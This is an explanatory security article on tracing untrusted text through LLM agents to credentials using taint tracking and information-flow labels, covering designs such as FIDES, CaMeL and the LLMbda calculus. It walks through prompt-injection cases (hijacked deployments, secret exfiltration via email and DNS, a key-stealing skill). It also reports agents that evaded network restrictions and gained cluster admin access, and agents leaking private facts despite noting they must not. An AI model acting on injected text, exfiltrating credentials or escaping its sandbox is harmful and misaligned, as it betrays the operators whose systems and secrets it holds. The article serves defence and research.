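# Tracing untrusted input through LLM agents to sensitive credentials

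## Taint, credentials and dependency graphs in an agent system

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a software tool to call, reads the result, and chooses again. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and handle tasks across email, files and web services. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, and many of its tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on some system. Taint analysis, a technique from software security, follows data from the point where it enters a program to the points where it could do harm. Information-flow control goes further and blocks operations that would send data somewhere a policy forbids. Security researchers now apply both to agents to learn whether a stranger's text can reach a company's credentials. They use dependency graphs, which record which systems rely on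 which, to estimate how far the damage would spread if it did.

### The agent loop

Before each action, the agent's software assembles a context, which is all the text the model will see when it chooses that action. The planner is the model call that reads the context and picks the action, usually a tool call consisting of a tool's name and some arguments (for an email tool, a recipient and a body). The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context, and calls the planner again. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) represents an execution as a sequence of steps, each a triple of tool, arguments and result. It defines the context at any step as everything that came before, including the model's own written reasoning, so a sentence from an email opened at the second step is still in the context at the ninth. Many agents also have a memory that persists after the session ends.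 The agent writes notes to it with one tool and fetches them with another, perhaps days later.

Some tools are functions in the agent's own code. Others come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol and may hold the credentials those tools need. An agent can also load skills, reusable packages of instructions and scripts, often from third parties.

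Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and prompt injection exploits this. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) defines prompt injection as embedding adversarial instructions in a model's input so that the model departs from its intended task. The attacker can type these instructions into the prompt (direct injection) or plant them in an email, web page, file or tool output that the agent reads later (indirect injection). An indirect attacker needs no account with the company and no access to the agent.

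In a hypothetical company, a support agent reads incoming customer email, keeps notes in memory and can send email. To answer technical questions, it can also read the company's code repository, which contains a secrets file with the key to the customer database. The agent can also call a deployment tool that releases new versions of the company's product. The tool runs on an MCP server that holds the deploy token. The agent can read the database key by opening the secrets file, but it has no access to the deploy token's value and can only have the server use the token. The secrets file and the server are both credential-bearing state, which means any file, variable, memory entry, log or tool server that holds a credential or can use one.

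### Sources, sinks and taint

The terms "source" and "sink" come from the analysis of ordinary programs. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1*, an introduction to the company's code-analysis tool, gives the example of a web application that inserts a username from a web request into the text of a database query, then runs the query. A visitor who enters query syntax instead of a name can change what the database does. The request parameter is the source, where the tracked data enters. The call that runs the query is the sink, where that data could do harm. The program has a flaw if data can travel from source to sink without a check.

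Plain data-flow analysis stops following the name when the program pastes it into the query, because the query is a new string with a new value. Taint tracking marks the name as tainted and passes the mark to anything built from it, so the query is still tainted when it reaches the sink. A sanitiser is a step that makes tainted data safe for a particular sink, for instance by escaping quotation marks, and the analysis stops following the flow there. If the programmers wrote an unusual sanitiser, the tool will not recognise it and will report a flaw that does not exist. For such queries, GitHub recommends a prepared statement or query parameter, which passes the name to the database separately from the query, so the database never reads it as a command.

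Unlike CodeQL, which examines code without running it, dynamic taint analysis tracks data as a program runs. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, defines the method formally. Each value is paired with a mark that is true if the value is tainted and false otherwise. A taint policy specifies which inputs introduce taint, how each operation passes it on, and where the program must check for it. Addition combines the marks with a logical "or", so the sum is tainted if either number is. In the paper's worked example, a program reads the number 20 from a user, doubles it, adds 5, and tries to jump to the instruction at address 45. The result is still marked as tainted, so the check halts the program before the jump, because an outsider's input should not determine which instruction runs next. The analysis can overtaint, marking a value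 that did not derive from a source and raising a false alarm, or undertaint, missing a real flow.

### Two kinds of label

A single taint bit records one fact, such as "a stranger wrote this". The company with the support agent needs two labels, because strangers might steer its systems and its secrets might get out. An integrity label marks whether data may be trusted to steer actions, and a confidentiality label marks who may receive the data. Both kinds of label date back to work on military computers in the 1970s.

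Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, were concerned with secrecy and defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information by someone without the right clearance or a need to know. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that ordinary access controls govern immediate access to a file but ignore the paths that a whole set of access rights opens up. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry supplied, and although every access is permitted, the editor secretly copies the file into a new one that Harry can read.

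Denning's remedy was to give every object a security class and specify, for each pair of classes, whether information may flow from one to the other. These permissions must be transitive, so if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. There must be a lowest class, for public information, and any two classes must have a least upper bound, which becomes the label of anything derived from both. A finite set of classes with these properties forms a lattice. Denning also counted flows in which nothing is copied. For example, if a program sets *b* to zero only when *a* is zero, anyone who later reads *b* learns something about *a*, even if the assignment never runs.

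In Sandhu's notation, where λ is the confidentiality label, the Bell-LaPadula rules are short:

- a program *s* may read an object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*);
- *s* may write to *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*).

A program running at the secret level therefore cannot write to a public file, whatever a malicious author has hidden inside it. Harry's editor fails under these rules if Tom's file is secret and Harry has no clearance.

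Biba's integrity model, set out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), deals with sabotage, meaning improper modification. Its strict version reverses both inequalities, so a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to objects no more trustworthy than itself. It also may not invoke a program of higher integrity, which is the rule that applies to the deployment tool. Applied literally, strict integrity would prevent the support agent from reading customer email if it ran at a high level and from deploying if it ran at a low level. MITRE's report also describes a "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. An agent could then open a customer's email but would lose access to the deployment tool. The report acknowledges that this policy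 has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of objects it needs and has to start afresh to get them back.

Sandhu shows that Biba's model is Bell-LaPadula's turned upside down, so a mechanism that enforces one can enforce the other. The labels themselves have to stay separate. If one label did both jobs, a program could read and write only objects with exactly its own label. For the support agent the labels would work roughly like this:

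| Part | Role | What to record or check |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | source | integrity: anyone may have written it |
| Secrets file | source | confidentiality: operators only |
| Notes in memory | sink, later a source | the labels of whatever text went in |
| Email tool | sink | may this recipient have this data? |
| Deployment tool | sink | may this text steer a deployment? |

Under these rules alone, customers could learn nothing from internal records and no email could trigger a protected action, so real systems need deliberate relabelling. Declassification releases selected confidential data, as when the agent tells customers the status of their own orders. Endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose, such as an order number from an email once a check has confirmed that it contains only digits. A sanitiser can justify either change, but someone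 still has to authorise it. Sandhu treats such steps as exceptions outside the lattice because they break transitivity. Data may pass from secret to sanitiser and from sanitiser to public, but not directly from secret to public. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the secure authorisation of these exceptions a longstanding challenge. It warns against endorsing a document because it has a valid signature, which proves where the document came from but not that it is safe to follow.

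### Why a language model breaks the tracking

Classical taint tracking works because a program stores each value in a known variable or memory cell and changes it by operations with known rules. A planner takes in its whole context as one stream of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and produces new text. There is no rule for telling which parts of the input produced which parts of the output. A language model also has no counterpart to the prepared statement. Developers can put delimiters around untrusted text and train a model to treat it as data, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that persistent attackers have kept getting past such separation.

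Rewording alone defeats a tracker that compares strings. In one of Cai and colleagues' test scenarios, an agent reads web pages and writes a research memo. Text on one page leads it to paraphrase a confidential patient note in the memo, which then contains the diagnosis and treatment but no exact phrase from the note. Their auditing tool, NeuroTaint, looks for similar meaning, so its taint label carries a confidence score between 0 and 1 instead of the classical single bit. Someone therefore has to choose the threshold at which data counts as tainted.

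If the support agent condenses four emails and a repository file into one note, a tracker needs a rule for whether to treat the note as being as untrusted as the least trusted email, as secret as the file, or both. It is safe to assume that the output depends on everything in the context, but under that assumption every piece of text soon carries every restriction. A stranger's words can also influence which tool the model calls without appearing in the call itself.

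### Disclosure and misuse

A credential can do damage without anyone stealing it, and the two forms of abuse call for different labels.

In disclosure, the secret value itself leaves the system. The support agent opens the secrets file, the database key enters the context, and the agent sends it out in an email. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Text in a log file alters the report, and the teammate receives secrets from the application's environment file. They point out that such leaks can occur even when every tool call matches the user's intent. Here, the list of calls would show only a file read and an email, both of which the user wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes a case from a shipping product, Anthropic's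 coding agent Claude Code. Text in a code file could lead the agent to read keys from an environment file and send them out inside a DNS lookup. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had let this one run without approval.

In misuse, an attacker causes a credential to be used without ever learning it. For example, a customer's email steers the support agent into calling the deployment tool, and the server presents its token as it would for any call. The token never enters the agent's context or outgoing mail, so searching them for it would find nothing. Qu and colleagues trace many such failures to "attribution confusion", the agent's inability to tell reliably whether an instruction came from its user or from the data.

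Untrusted data can cause misuse without containing an instruction. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and stores its details. When the user asks it to pay on Tuesday, the agent follows the right steps but uses the attacker's account number, which was on the invoice. The support agent would fail in the same way if an engineer asked it to deploy the version a customer had recommended and it copied the version number from the customer's email. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss this because a version number is not a command.

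A confidentiality label on the database key, checked at the email tool, can stop disclosure. It doesn't prevent misuse of the deploy token, because that misuse moves no secret data. Preventing it takes an integrity label on the customer's text, checked at the deployment tool. One abuse can also lead to the other. For example, someone who has obtained the database key can use it from their own machine, where the agent's logs won't record it.

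Third-party skills complicate taint tracking because they can leak a credential without passing it through the model's context. Qu and colleagues describe an image-generation skill whose hidden code reads a user's login key and sends it to a remote server. A tracker that monitors only what the planner reads and writes would miss this leak. They also cite an audit of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

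### Why two graphs

Suppose an audit finds that text from a customer's email reached the arguments of the deployment tool. A data-flow graph of the agent, whose nodes are emails, notes, files and tool calls, shows the path the text took and where a check could block it. The effects of the deploy token depend on systems outside the agent. Whoever holds the token can replace the code of the company's product, which may hold its own keys, such as one for a payment provider, and other services may accept whatever the product sends them. The database key gives access to a different set of systems. Mapping all these systems requires a dependency graph, whose nodes are components and whose directed edges record which components rely on, or can affect, others. Any estimate of a cascade, the spread of a compromise from one component to the next, is based on this graph. The credentials connect the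 two graphs. The database key, for example, is an end point in the data-flow graph and a starting point in the dependency graph.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident at OpenAI that illustrates how much a dependency graph can matter. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents had access to a shared package registry, a service for downloading software. The registry could make outbound requests on their behalf, and its writable storage let runs in separate sandboxes exchange messages. The agents used it to get round network restrictions, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them, so a tracker looking for text from outsiders would have had no source to start from. A dependency graph could have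 shown the route if someone had drawn the edge from the package registry to the open internet.

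## Security labels in the planning loop

No one can reliably trace a sentence through a language model, but the software around the model is easier to control because it handles every message going in and every tool call coming out. It can label both and refuse any call whose labels break a rule.

### An early design: f-secure

An early system of this kind, f-secure, keeps all untrusted text away from the planner. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) split the agent into a language-model planner, a rule-based executor, and a monitor between them. The planner writes one step at a time. If a step reads an outside document, the planner gets back only a numbered reference to the result. It can then write "summarise result 1" without seeing the text, and the executor starts a separate model to summarise it. The monitor checks each item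 in a result separately, so if a search returns three emails and one is from an untrusted sender, the planner can still read the other two.

Wu and colleagues call their security property execution trace non-compromise. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of all the information the agent could reach, identical in their trusted parts and free to differ elsewhere. For any query *q* and any sequence of steps π,

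Pr[π | *q*, Q₁] = Pr[π | *q*, Q₂].

Untrusted input therefore cannot change the probability that the agent takes any particular series of steps. The definition uses probabilities because a model may plan differently on two runs with the same input.

Wu and colleagues proved this for their formal model of f-secure. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues object that the working system still lets untrusted data affect plans indirectly. For example, untrusted data could make a step fail, and the planner would then write a new one. The design also has no confidentiality labels, so no rule governs who may receive a secret. Girrens and Wang point out that f-secure also doesn't check the integrity of every tool argument. The support agent's planner could write "deploy the version named in result 1" without reading the customer's email, and the executor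 would pass the customer's version number to the deployment tool.

### How labels move in FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built software that can let untrusted text into the context, but records that the text is there and restricts what the agent may do afterwards. They set out the rules for a basic planner that reads everything. Their full system, FIDES, uses the same rules but can also hide results from the planner by storing them in variables.

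Every message, tool call, argument and stored item carries a pair of labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and the confidentiality label is L (public) or H (secret). The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", with T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, so both labels become more restrictive as they go up. The join, written ⊔, is Denning's least upper bound, taken separately for each half of the pair:

(*i*₁, *c*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *c*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂), where T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H.

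Text derived from a trusted secret and an untrusted public email is therefore labelled (U, H).

Two levels of secrecy are too few for most companies, so the confidentiality label can instead be a set of permitted readers. The join of two labels is then the intersection of their sets. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya sends a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco asks about them in a separate message. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send Marco a reply without asking, even though no attacker is involved.

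The basic planner's loop runs as follows.

1. The context starts at (T, L), because system and user messages count as trusted and public by default. When a message *m* arrives, the context label becomes ℓ_context ⊔ ℓ_*m*.
2. The model reads the context and responds. The response takes the label of the whole context. If the response is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get that label.
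3. A policy engine checks the labels, and the tool runs only if the call passes.
4. The result gets a label of its own and goes back to step 1 as a new message.

For a tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the label in step 4 is

ℓ_result = ℓ_*f* ⊔ ℓ_*a*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ_*a*ₙ ⊔ ⨆ { τ(*x*) : *x* ∈ R(*f*) }.

Here ℓ_*f* is the label on the choice of tool, R(*f*) is the set of stores the tool may read, and τ(*x*) is the label of store *x*. Any store the tool may write to gets the same label as the result, so a note saved in memory keeps the restrictions on the text that went into it.

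The formula is deliberately conservative because R(*f*) includes everything the tool may read, even if none of it appears in the result. The deployment server reads its token on every call, so if the company lists the token in R(*f*), even the reply "deployment complete" is labelled secret, and someone would have to declassify it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a similar running total, called the current label. In that design, a sub-agent can read untrusted text and return a sealed result with its own label. The outer agent's label rises only if the outer agent opens the result.

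### Two checks before a tool runs

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first applies to consequential actions, such as payments or deployments, and requires the call and all its arguments to be trusted:

ℓ_*f* ⊔ ℓ_*a*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ_*a*ₙ = (T, any).

The second applies to tools that send information out. If *S* is the set of people allowed to read an argument and *R* is the set of people who will receive it, the call may proceed only if

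*R* ⊆ *S*.

For an email, *R* is the list of recipients. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) expresses both policies in the same form. Each tool has a maximum label π_*f* for the call and a maximum label π_*i* for each argument. A call passes if ℓ_*f* ⊑ π_*f* and every ℓ_*aᵢ* ⊑ π_*i*.

A company can require both checks to pass or only one. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the email tool run if either a version of the confidentiality check or a version of the integrity check passed, but they required both for adding participants to a calendar event. Under the email rule, an engineer working in a trusted context could have the agent email a key to a contractor who isn't on the list of readers. They justify this by assuming that a release from a trusted context is intentional, but the rule would also allow a model to send a secret to the wrong person by mistake.

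They also loosened the integrity check for payments and password changes, so that it tests only the label on the call and ignores the arguments. This makes no difference for the basic planner, because the call and its arguments share a label. But if FIDES has hidden an invoice in a variable, the planner can make a trusted call that contains an untrusted account number, which the looser check allows. The deployment tool would need the full formula, because otherwise a customer could choose the version that the company deploys.

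### The support agent, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks the support agent to handle new customer email. For simplicity, we treat the email as public and the secrets file as readable only by operators.

| Event | Label on the new text | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer assigns the task | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The agent reads a customer's email | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| The agent opens the secrets file | (U, H) | (U, H) |

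Only operators can edit the secrets file, so its contents are trusted on disk. The contents are labeled untrusted when the planner reads them, because a stranger's text was in the context when it decided to open the file, and ℓ_*f* carries that untrusted status into the result.

If the agent now tries to email the database key to the customer, the confidentiality check stops it. The body of the email has the context's label, so *S* contains only operators, while *R* contains the customer. The check doesn't search the text for the key, so rewording or encoding the key makes no difference. It would also block a harmless thank-you note to the customer, because the note would have the same label.

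Blocking the deployment requires the integrity check. Suppose the customer's email steers the agent to the deployment tool before the agent has read any secrets. The context is (U, L) and the arguments are public, so a confidentiality check would pass. The deploy token is on the MCP server, not in the context or the arguments, so its label could enter the calculation only through R(*f*), when the tool returns a result. By then the new version is live. The integrity check blocks the call before it runs because the context contains untrusted text.

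Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, describes a similar case. An agent reads a stranger's bug report in a public code repository, then opens a secrets file and tries to post the contents as a public comment. FIDES allows the agent to open the file, since nothing has yet left the system, but the confidentiality check blocks the comment. If the report instead leads the agent to try to overwrite a file in the repository, the integrity check blocks the change. Developers can also have the software ask a person for approval when a check fails.

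### What the guarantee covers

The basic planner protects integrity by ensuring that no consequential tool runs after it has read untrusted text, provided that the labels are correct and every call goes through the check. This holds however persuasive the text is, because the check doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. The model can still misunderstand a trusted request, and a stranger can still prevent a deployment by getting untrusted text into the context.

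For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues use a property from earlier work on taint tracking, explicit secrecy. Take one path through the loop, meaning one particular series of model queries and tool calls, and let *g* be the function that turns the contents of the stores before the path into their contents after it. Write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ when two versions of the stores have the same public data. Explicit secrecy requires that

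if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂).

If the agent follows the same path, replacing the database key with a different one changes nothing an outsider can see. The analysis assumes a deterministic model and leaves out signals such as timing and network packet length.

Both promises depend on the labels, which are easy to get wrong. In Agent Framework, Microsoft treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads customer email, a stranger's instructions are treated like the company's own data and pass the integrity check. The default label for user messages would be just as dangerous in a chatbot that customers type into directly. Even careful labels involve guesses. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. For their tests, they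 marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no such list of the attacks it will face.

Tools can also make the labels unreliable by keeping data between calls. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out that systems like FIDES label a result mainly from the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. If a tool has kept a secret from an earlier call, its next result may contain that secret under a public label. Costa and colleagues' formula would cover the stored secret if R(*f*) included it, but the company would have to know the tool was storing it.

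The other assumption is complete mediation, which means that no action can bypass the check. The image-generation skill that Qu and colleagues describe violates this assumption because its hidden code acts without a tool call from the planner. Microsoft's experimental label checks in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also fall short of complete mediation because they cover only some tools and a single MCP server.

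### Leaks through the choice of action

Explicit secrecy compares runs that follow the same path, so it doesn't count what an outsider learns from the path itself. Suppose an agent reads the database key and then uses one bit of it to choose which of two public web pages to open. Neither request contains any part of the key, but anyone who can see which page the agent opened learns that bit. 128 such choices would reveal an entire 128-bit key. The agent can also leak information by not acting, if a different secret would have made it act.

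Costa and colleagues knowingly accepted this gap rather than enforce noninterference, the stronger property that secrets have no effect on what outsiders observe. They argue that enforcing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after any call that might have read a secret, and they note the same compromise in phone and browser security tools.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, think this gives up too much. They argue that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because control can then leak data efficiently. This applies to agents, since the text an agent reads can become the plan it follows. They also object that the gap is hard to audit. FIDES has an optional exception for small values such as yes or no, and someone reviewing a run can't tell whether a value that passed was a harmless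 release or a leak.

The integrity check can close part of the gap. If a company requires a trusted context for every call that an outsider can observe, a stranger's text can't steer those calls. But agents also reveal secrets when there is no attacker. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, tested browser agents that learned a private fact on one website and then did a task on another. The user had told them not to share personal details. In one scenario, the agent reads that the user belongs to a trade union, then registers the user for a community event, either through the union or by choosing "Continue without an organization". Both options complete the task, but agents that had read the membership record chose the union in 90.3% of sessions.

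Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents carrying a secret revealed it through their actions 61.1% of the time. Some of the secrets concerned account security, such as which second factor protected an account or how its owner could recover it. In 18.1% of sessions the agent wrote in its memory that it mustn't share the information, and in 56.7% of those it revealed it anyway. These agents had no label system, so the results aren't failures of FIDES. They do suggest that the flows that explicit secrecy doesn't cover are common in ordinary use, at least when a website offers a choice that matches the secret, and that telling the model to be discreet is a poor substitute for a check.

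### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which developers can write the agent's loop and a model can write its plans. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The interpreter also keeps a program-counter label, which records what information influenced the decision to run the current code. If the program branches on a secret, everything it computes inside the branch becomes secret, even a fixed phrase such as "see our help page". In the web-page example, the address of the chosen page would be secret, so a check at the browsing tool could block it.

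Adding that label isn't enough, because a branch can also leak information when it doesn't run. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program for the task and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. In their example, the program sets a variable called "rich" to false unless a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. For a wealthy customer the assignment never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, and the program can send a public email that depends on it. Denning described this kind of flow in 1976. The LLMbda interpreter prevents the equivalent leak through conversations by blocking additions to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret. Relabelling the conversation inside the branch wouldn't prevent the leak, because the conversation would stay public on runs that skipped the branch.

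The guarantee they proved is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Take two starting states that look the same to an observer and differ only in things the observer may not see. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each outcome the observer might see from the two states. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or end when a check blocks them. The definition requires a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

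μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every outcome *q*.

Suppose that with one database key the agent sends reply A in 50% of runs, sends reply B in 30%, and gets stuck in 20%. With another key, it sends A in 40%, sends B in 40%, and gets stuck in 20%. The larger figures for each reply add up to 50% + 40% = 90%, which is under 100%, so a suitable ω exists and the definition allows the difference. If one key led to reply A in 90% of runs and the other to reply B in 90%, ω would have to add up to 180%, which is impossible. In general, the statistical distance between the two sets of reply probabilities can be at most the average of the two probabilities of getting stuck, so the sets must match exactly when every run finishes. In the first example, the distance is 10 percentage points and the limit is 20.

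Whether a run gets stuck can therefore still reveal something about a secret. One bit may not matter much, but an attacker who can keep restarting the agent can collect more. CaMeL has this weakness because its retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Garby and colleagues put the retry loop inside the calculus. The theorem covers every program in the calculus, including code a model writes during a run, but not outside software that restarts a stuck agent. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't weaken the protection of secrets.

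The stricter rules make agents harder to build. An agent that writes code usually runs it, reads the errors and tries again, but under these rules the first untrusted result would taint every later attempt. Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, therefore develops its plan on an artificial copy of its environment, where all data counts as trusted, and runs the finished plan on the real data only once. Some tasks require Randori to act on an untrusted file, so it may also write endorsements into the plan before it sees any outside data.

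The evaluation of Randori used 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and ran each task three times. Without endorsement, which relaxes the integrity rules, successful runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The margins of error are about 20 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. With MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policy checks on and 34 with them off. Endorsement accounts for only part of Randori's lead, since Randori without it still completed eight more runs than CaMeL with checks on. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

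Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding endorsement would block that attack, but it would also block the legitimate task. The total is also low in large part because Randori plans before it reads outside data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan would never contain the tool calls the attack needed, regardless of the labels. The benchmark counts attacks that reach their goal and doesn't measure how much an outsider could infer from the agent's choices, so it can't show how much the stronger confidentiality guarantee helps in practice. The theorem also assumes that all data sources are inside the program. Randori's bank account was a simulation written in the calculus, and a live tool would again need correct labels and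 a check on every call.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also uses a program-counter label, but it checks the entire plan before running any of it, so it can examine both branches of every decision. Turning on its label checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of that loss to the integrity rule, because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

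## Keeping labels from spreading to everything

If the whole context shares one label, a single customer email stops the support agent from deploying anything for the rest of the session. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to save a summary of the email in its notes and then deploy version 4.2. The email has no bearing on the deployment, but the integrity check blocks it because the call comes from an untrusted context. Confidentiality labels cause the same problem, as with the blocked thank-you note to a customer. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, call this label creep, a term from older information-flow research. Restrictive labels spread until the software blocks nearly every action or asks a person to approve it.

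### What label creep costs

Most measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office suite (called "workspace"), a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack, and includes 97 user tasks such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. For the security tests, researchers plant an attacker's instruction in data the agent will read, and pair each user task with each attack goal in the same environment. Zhong and colleagues ran 629 such pairs. Task success is the share of user tasks the agent completes, and attack success is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

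Costa and colleagues measured label creep by turning on policy checks for a basic planner running on GPT-4o. With no attacker, task success fell from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks, from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 75.0% to 37.0% on workspace tasks. Success on travel tasks didn't fall, because many of the tools they need are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data gets out.

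Not all of those blocked tasks are false alarms. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data the agent finds is *d*. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if some sequence works whatever the data turns out to be:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*.

Deploying version 4.2 is data-independent. If the engineer instead says "go back to the previous version if the customer reports that this one is broken", the task is data-dependent because the right action depends on the email. Even a perfect tracker would flag that deployment, since the email does influence it. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as data-dependent, but about 43% in banking and on Slack. Better tracking can therefore remove much of the label creep, but a large share of tasks needs another approach.

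### Hiding text from the planner

FIDES compares the label of each tool result with the label of the context. If adding the result would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name in a tool call, and FIDES replaces it with the contents and their label just before the policy check. The call and its arguments can therefore have different labels.

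For the engineer's request, the run would go like this:

1. The agent reads the email, and its body goes into a variable, `email_body`.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model, a separate model call with no tools, to summarise `email_body`. The result goes into a second variable, `summary`, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner saves `summary` to the notes, and the note keeps the untrusted label.
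4. The planner calls the deployment tool with "4.2". Its context is still trusted, so the call passes.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this pairing of a planner and a quarantined model in 2023, under the name Dual LLM.

Rolling back to the previous version is harder, because the planner has to learn something about the email. It could open the variable, but that would permanently taint its context. FIDES also lets it ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as true or false. The label then records the answer's type as well as its source. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A company could let an untrusted Boolean influence a deployment while still barring untrusted text. A customer who lies about a fault could then trigger the rollback, but couldn't choose the version. Each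 further true-or-false question would give the customer another bit of influence, so a careful policy would also limit the number of questions.

The quarantined model still reads hostile text, which might lead it to write an empty or misleading summary. The design protects only the planner's choice of actions, and that protection depends on the policy checks because the planner can open a variable. With the checks off, Costa and colleagues counted 21 successful attacks on FIDES, compared with 152 on the basic planner. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three attacks as successful, but inspection showed that none had broken the policy. The tested version didn't include restricted answers, so these results don't show how well those work.

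Planners also use variables poorly. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and sometimes fetched untrusted data that it didn't need. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

### Writing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further. Its planner writes the whole program from the user's request alone, and the interpreter checks policies at tool calls, as the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes. For the engineer's request, the program might be:

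```
email = read_email()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", email)
save_note(summary)
deploy("4.2")
```

The interpreter records that `summary` depends on the email and that "4.2" came from the engineer. Reading the email doesn't affect the last line, because the planner wrote that line beforehand. Similarly, a thank-you note whose wording is already in the program doesn't depend on the secrets file, even if an earlier line opened that file.

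The price is flexibility. A program can branch on what a value contains, but the planner can't read the email and then think of a new step. Branches also bring back some of the restrictions. In Girrens and Wang's SPA, a step *s* that uses the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has the label

λ_eff(*s*) = pc ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ),

where pc is the program-counter label. If the rollback sits inside a branch that tests the email, pc is untrusted and SPA rejects the plan, even though the engineer asked for exactly that.

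*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fixes a graph of tool calls in advance instead of a program. This "tool dependency graph" is a plan for one task, not a map of which systems rely on which. Each node is a tool call, and an edge shows that one call needs another's result. The planner marks arguments that aren't available yet as "unknown", and a model fills them in during the run. The agent may also add calls during the run, but only to read-only tools.

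This puts a hard limit on which tools can change anything, so an email can't add a deployment to a plan that has none. It doesn't limit the tools' arguments in the same way. If the engineer asks the agent to deploy the version named in a ticket, text in the ticket can still affect which version number the model fills in. To address this, An and colleagues let the model "carry out" any instruction it finds by making a fake tool call, which returns a made-up success message. The model then tends to go back to the user's task. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, adding the fake calls cut the attack success rate from 4.77% to 0.64%. The method is useful, but it depends on how the model reacts to the fake call.

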